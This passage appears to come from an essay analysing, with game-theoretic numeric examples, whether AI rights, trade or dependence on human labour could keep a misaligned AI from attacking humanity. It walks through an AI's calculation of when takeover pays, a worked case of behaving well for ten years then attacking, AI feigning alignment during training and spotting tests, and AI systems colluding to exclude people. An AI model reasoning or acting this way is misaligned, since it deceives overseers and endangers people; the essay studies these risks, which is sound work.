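Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides towards this result. A company that owns an AI will want to replace it if the AI wastes resources on its own goals. The AI knows this, so it has a reason to attack first. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A treaty not to attack wouldn't help much, because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue over the breach.

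They also consider giving AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting people make it work for them. In their example, the AI then does better by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000), and people do better by putting it to work (3,500) than by leaving it alone (3,000).

This peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough for both sides, and no version of the right could keep the peace.

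They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. People might then offer an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal would make both sides better off, and most would be small enough for a court to enforce. An attack would end all future deals, so each side would have more to lose by attacking. The AI would also have wealth that a court could take away, so fines and other penalties would be useful again.

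Suppose trade is worth 100 units a year to each side, forever. If each side values each year's gains 4% less than the previous year's, that trade is worth about 2,500 today. Peace is then worth 5,500 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. An AI that expects people to keep the peace would then do best by keeping it too.

However, an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking first. In this simple version, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side also has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein point out that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war, though Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

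They accept that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity without risk might not need anything from us. The MIRI essay is about that kind of AI, so its pessimistic conclusions and their hopeful ones are largely about different systems. But a weaker AI might become that strong, perhaps with the help of what it earns by trading.

### A need that ends

Butler's version of the argument is the strongest today. AI can't run without people who build power stations, make chips and repair cables, so an AI that killed everyone this year would soon lose its electricity. But an AI could try to build robots to do this work.

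While it still depends on people, an AI does better to deal with them than to attack at once if

$$V + C > G$$

Here $V$ is the value to the AI of what people would keep supplying, minus what it would give them in return. $C$ is the harm a conflict would do to the AI, including the risk of losing. $G$ is what the AI would gain by taking people's land, energy and other resources. How people and the AI would divide the benefits of a deal is a separate question, which depends on bargaining.

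Suppose an AI needs people to run its factories for ten more years, and their work is worth 20 units a year to it. Taking everything people have would be worth 100 units. The AI would lose 60 units in a conflict now, but 5 fewer for each year it waits, as it builds up its defences.

| Years from now | Value of the work still to come ($V$) | Cost of conflict ($C$) | $V + C$ | Gain from taking ($G$) |
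|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 60 | 260 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 35 | 135 | 100 |
| 7 | 60 | 25 | 85 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

By year seven, attacking is worth more to the AI than keeping the peace forever, even though it will still need people for another three years.

But the AI can also wait. An attack in year seven would gain the AI 100 − 25 = 75 units. If it waited until year ten, it would get another 60 units of work first and then gain 100 − 10 = 90 by attacking, for a total of 150. As long as it loses little by getting the resources later, it does better to behave well for ten years and attack when its robots are ready.

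Even if an AI kept its promises for ten years, people would therefore learn very little about whether it would keep them in the eleventh. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly warn that an AI with the wrong goals might pretend to behave properly for as long as people are teaching it values. Better evidence would come from situations where the AI believes it no longer needs anyone, but a capable system might recognise those as tests.

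### Why the end of the need weakens earlier promises

People may not get even the peaceful years before trade ends, because both sides can see the end coming. In the earlier example, trade worth 100 units a year was enough to keep the peace because it would last for ever. If it will last only 20 years, it is worth about 1,360 today. Peace is then worth 4,360 to each side, less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, so the promise of peace is too weak from the day they make it.

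At 4%, trade would have to continue for about 41 years to be worth the necessary 2,000. Suppose both sides know trade will end in 60 years. A peaceful agreement makes sense today, but in 19 years only 41 years of trade will remain, and soon afterwards each side will do better by attacking. Each then has a reason to strike a little before the other, and even earlier if it expects the other to reason the same way.

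The problem remains even if it is uncertain when the need will end. If there is a 10% chance each year that it will end, the same trade is worth only about 700 today. People therefore get far less protection from a need that might last a century than from one that probably will.

Human promises have the same weakness. People need a misaligned AI only until they can build a better one, and then its owner would gain by replacing it. Salib and Goldstein point out that people cannot credibly promise to keep respecting an AI's right not to be deleted as AI improves. An AI that expects people to break their promises once they no longer need it has less reason to keep its own promises.

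### What could make the promises hold

While an AI still needs people, they could ask for things that will remain useful after it no longer does. An AI's promise to share its wealth in 20 years is worth little if nobody will be able to enforce it. Control of its chips, a reliable way to inspect its goals, or defences it can't disable would still be useful then. People should want these things because they would continue to constrain the AI, and it might refuse them for the same reason, but it has more reason to agree while it still needs people.

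Someone else could enforce the bargain. Human courts and police can do this only while they are strong enough, and Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that AI systems would eventually become too powerful for people to restrain without help from other AI. People would then need some AI systems they could trust to uphold the law. But if developers knew how to build trustworthy systems, they could avoid much of the danger by building only those.

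AI systems might also want the law to protect their own property. If thousands of them with different goals rely on the same property rights, a weaker one may object when a stronger one robs people, since it could be robbed next. This is the most hopeful part of Hanson's argument, but it works less well if one system is far ahead of the rest or if the systems are copies with the same goals. AI systems could also agree to protect one another's property and exclude people, as many societies have excluded outsiders.

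An AI might hold back from attacking people because it isn't sure it has stopped needing them. Its robots could fail in some way it hasn't foreseen, or people could have hidden a means of shutting it down. It might even suspect that its world is a simulation run by someone who would punish it for attacking. Because its restraint depends on what it believes, people could be safe for a while even if it didn't need them. But its doubts might not last, because it can investigate them.

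An AI that cared at least slightly about people for their own sake would have a reason to keep them alive even if it didn't need them. According to MIRI's essay, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts. Growing their food takes far more energy, because crops store only about 1% of the light that falls on them, but it still takes only about 0.05% of the sunlight reaching Earth.
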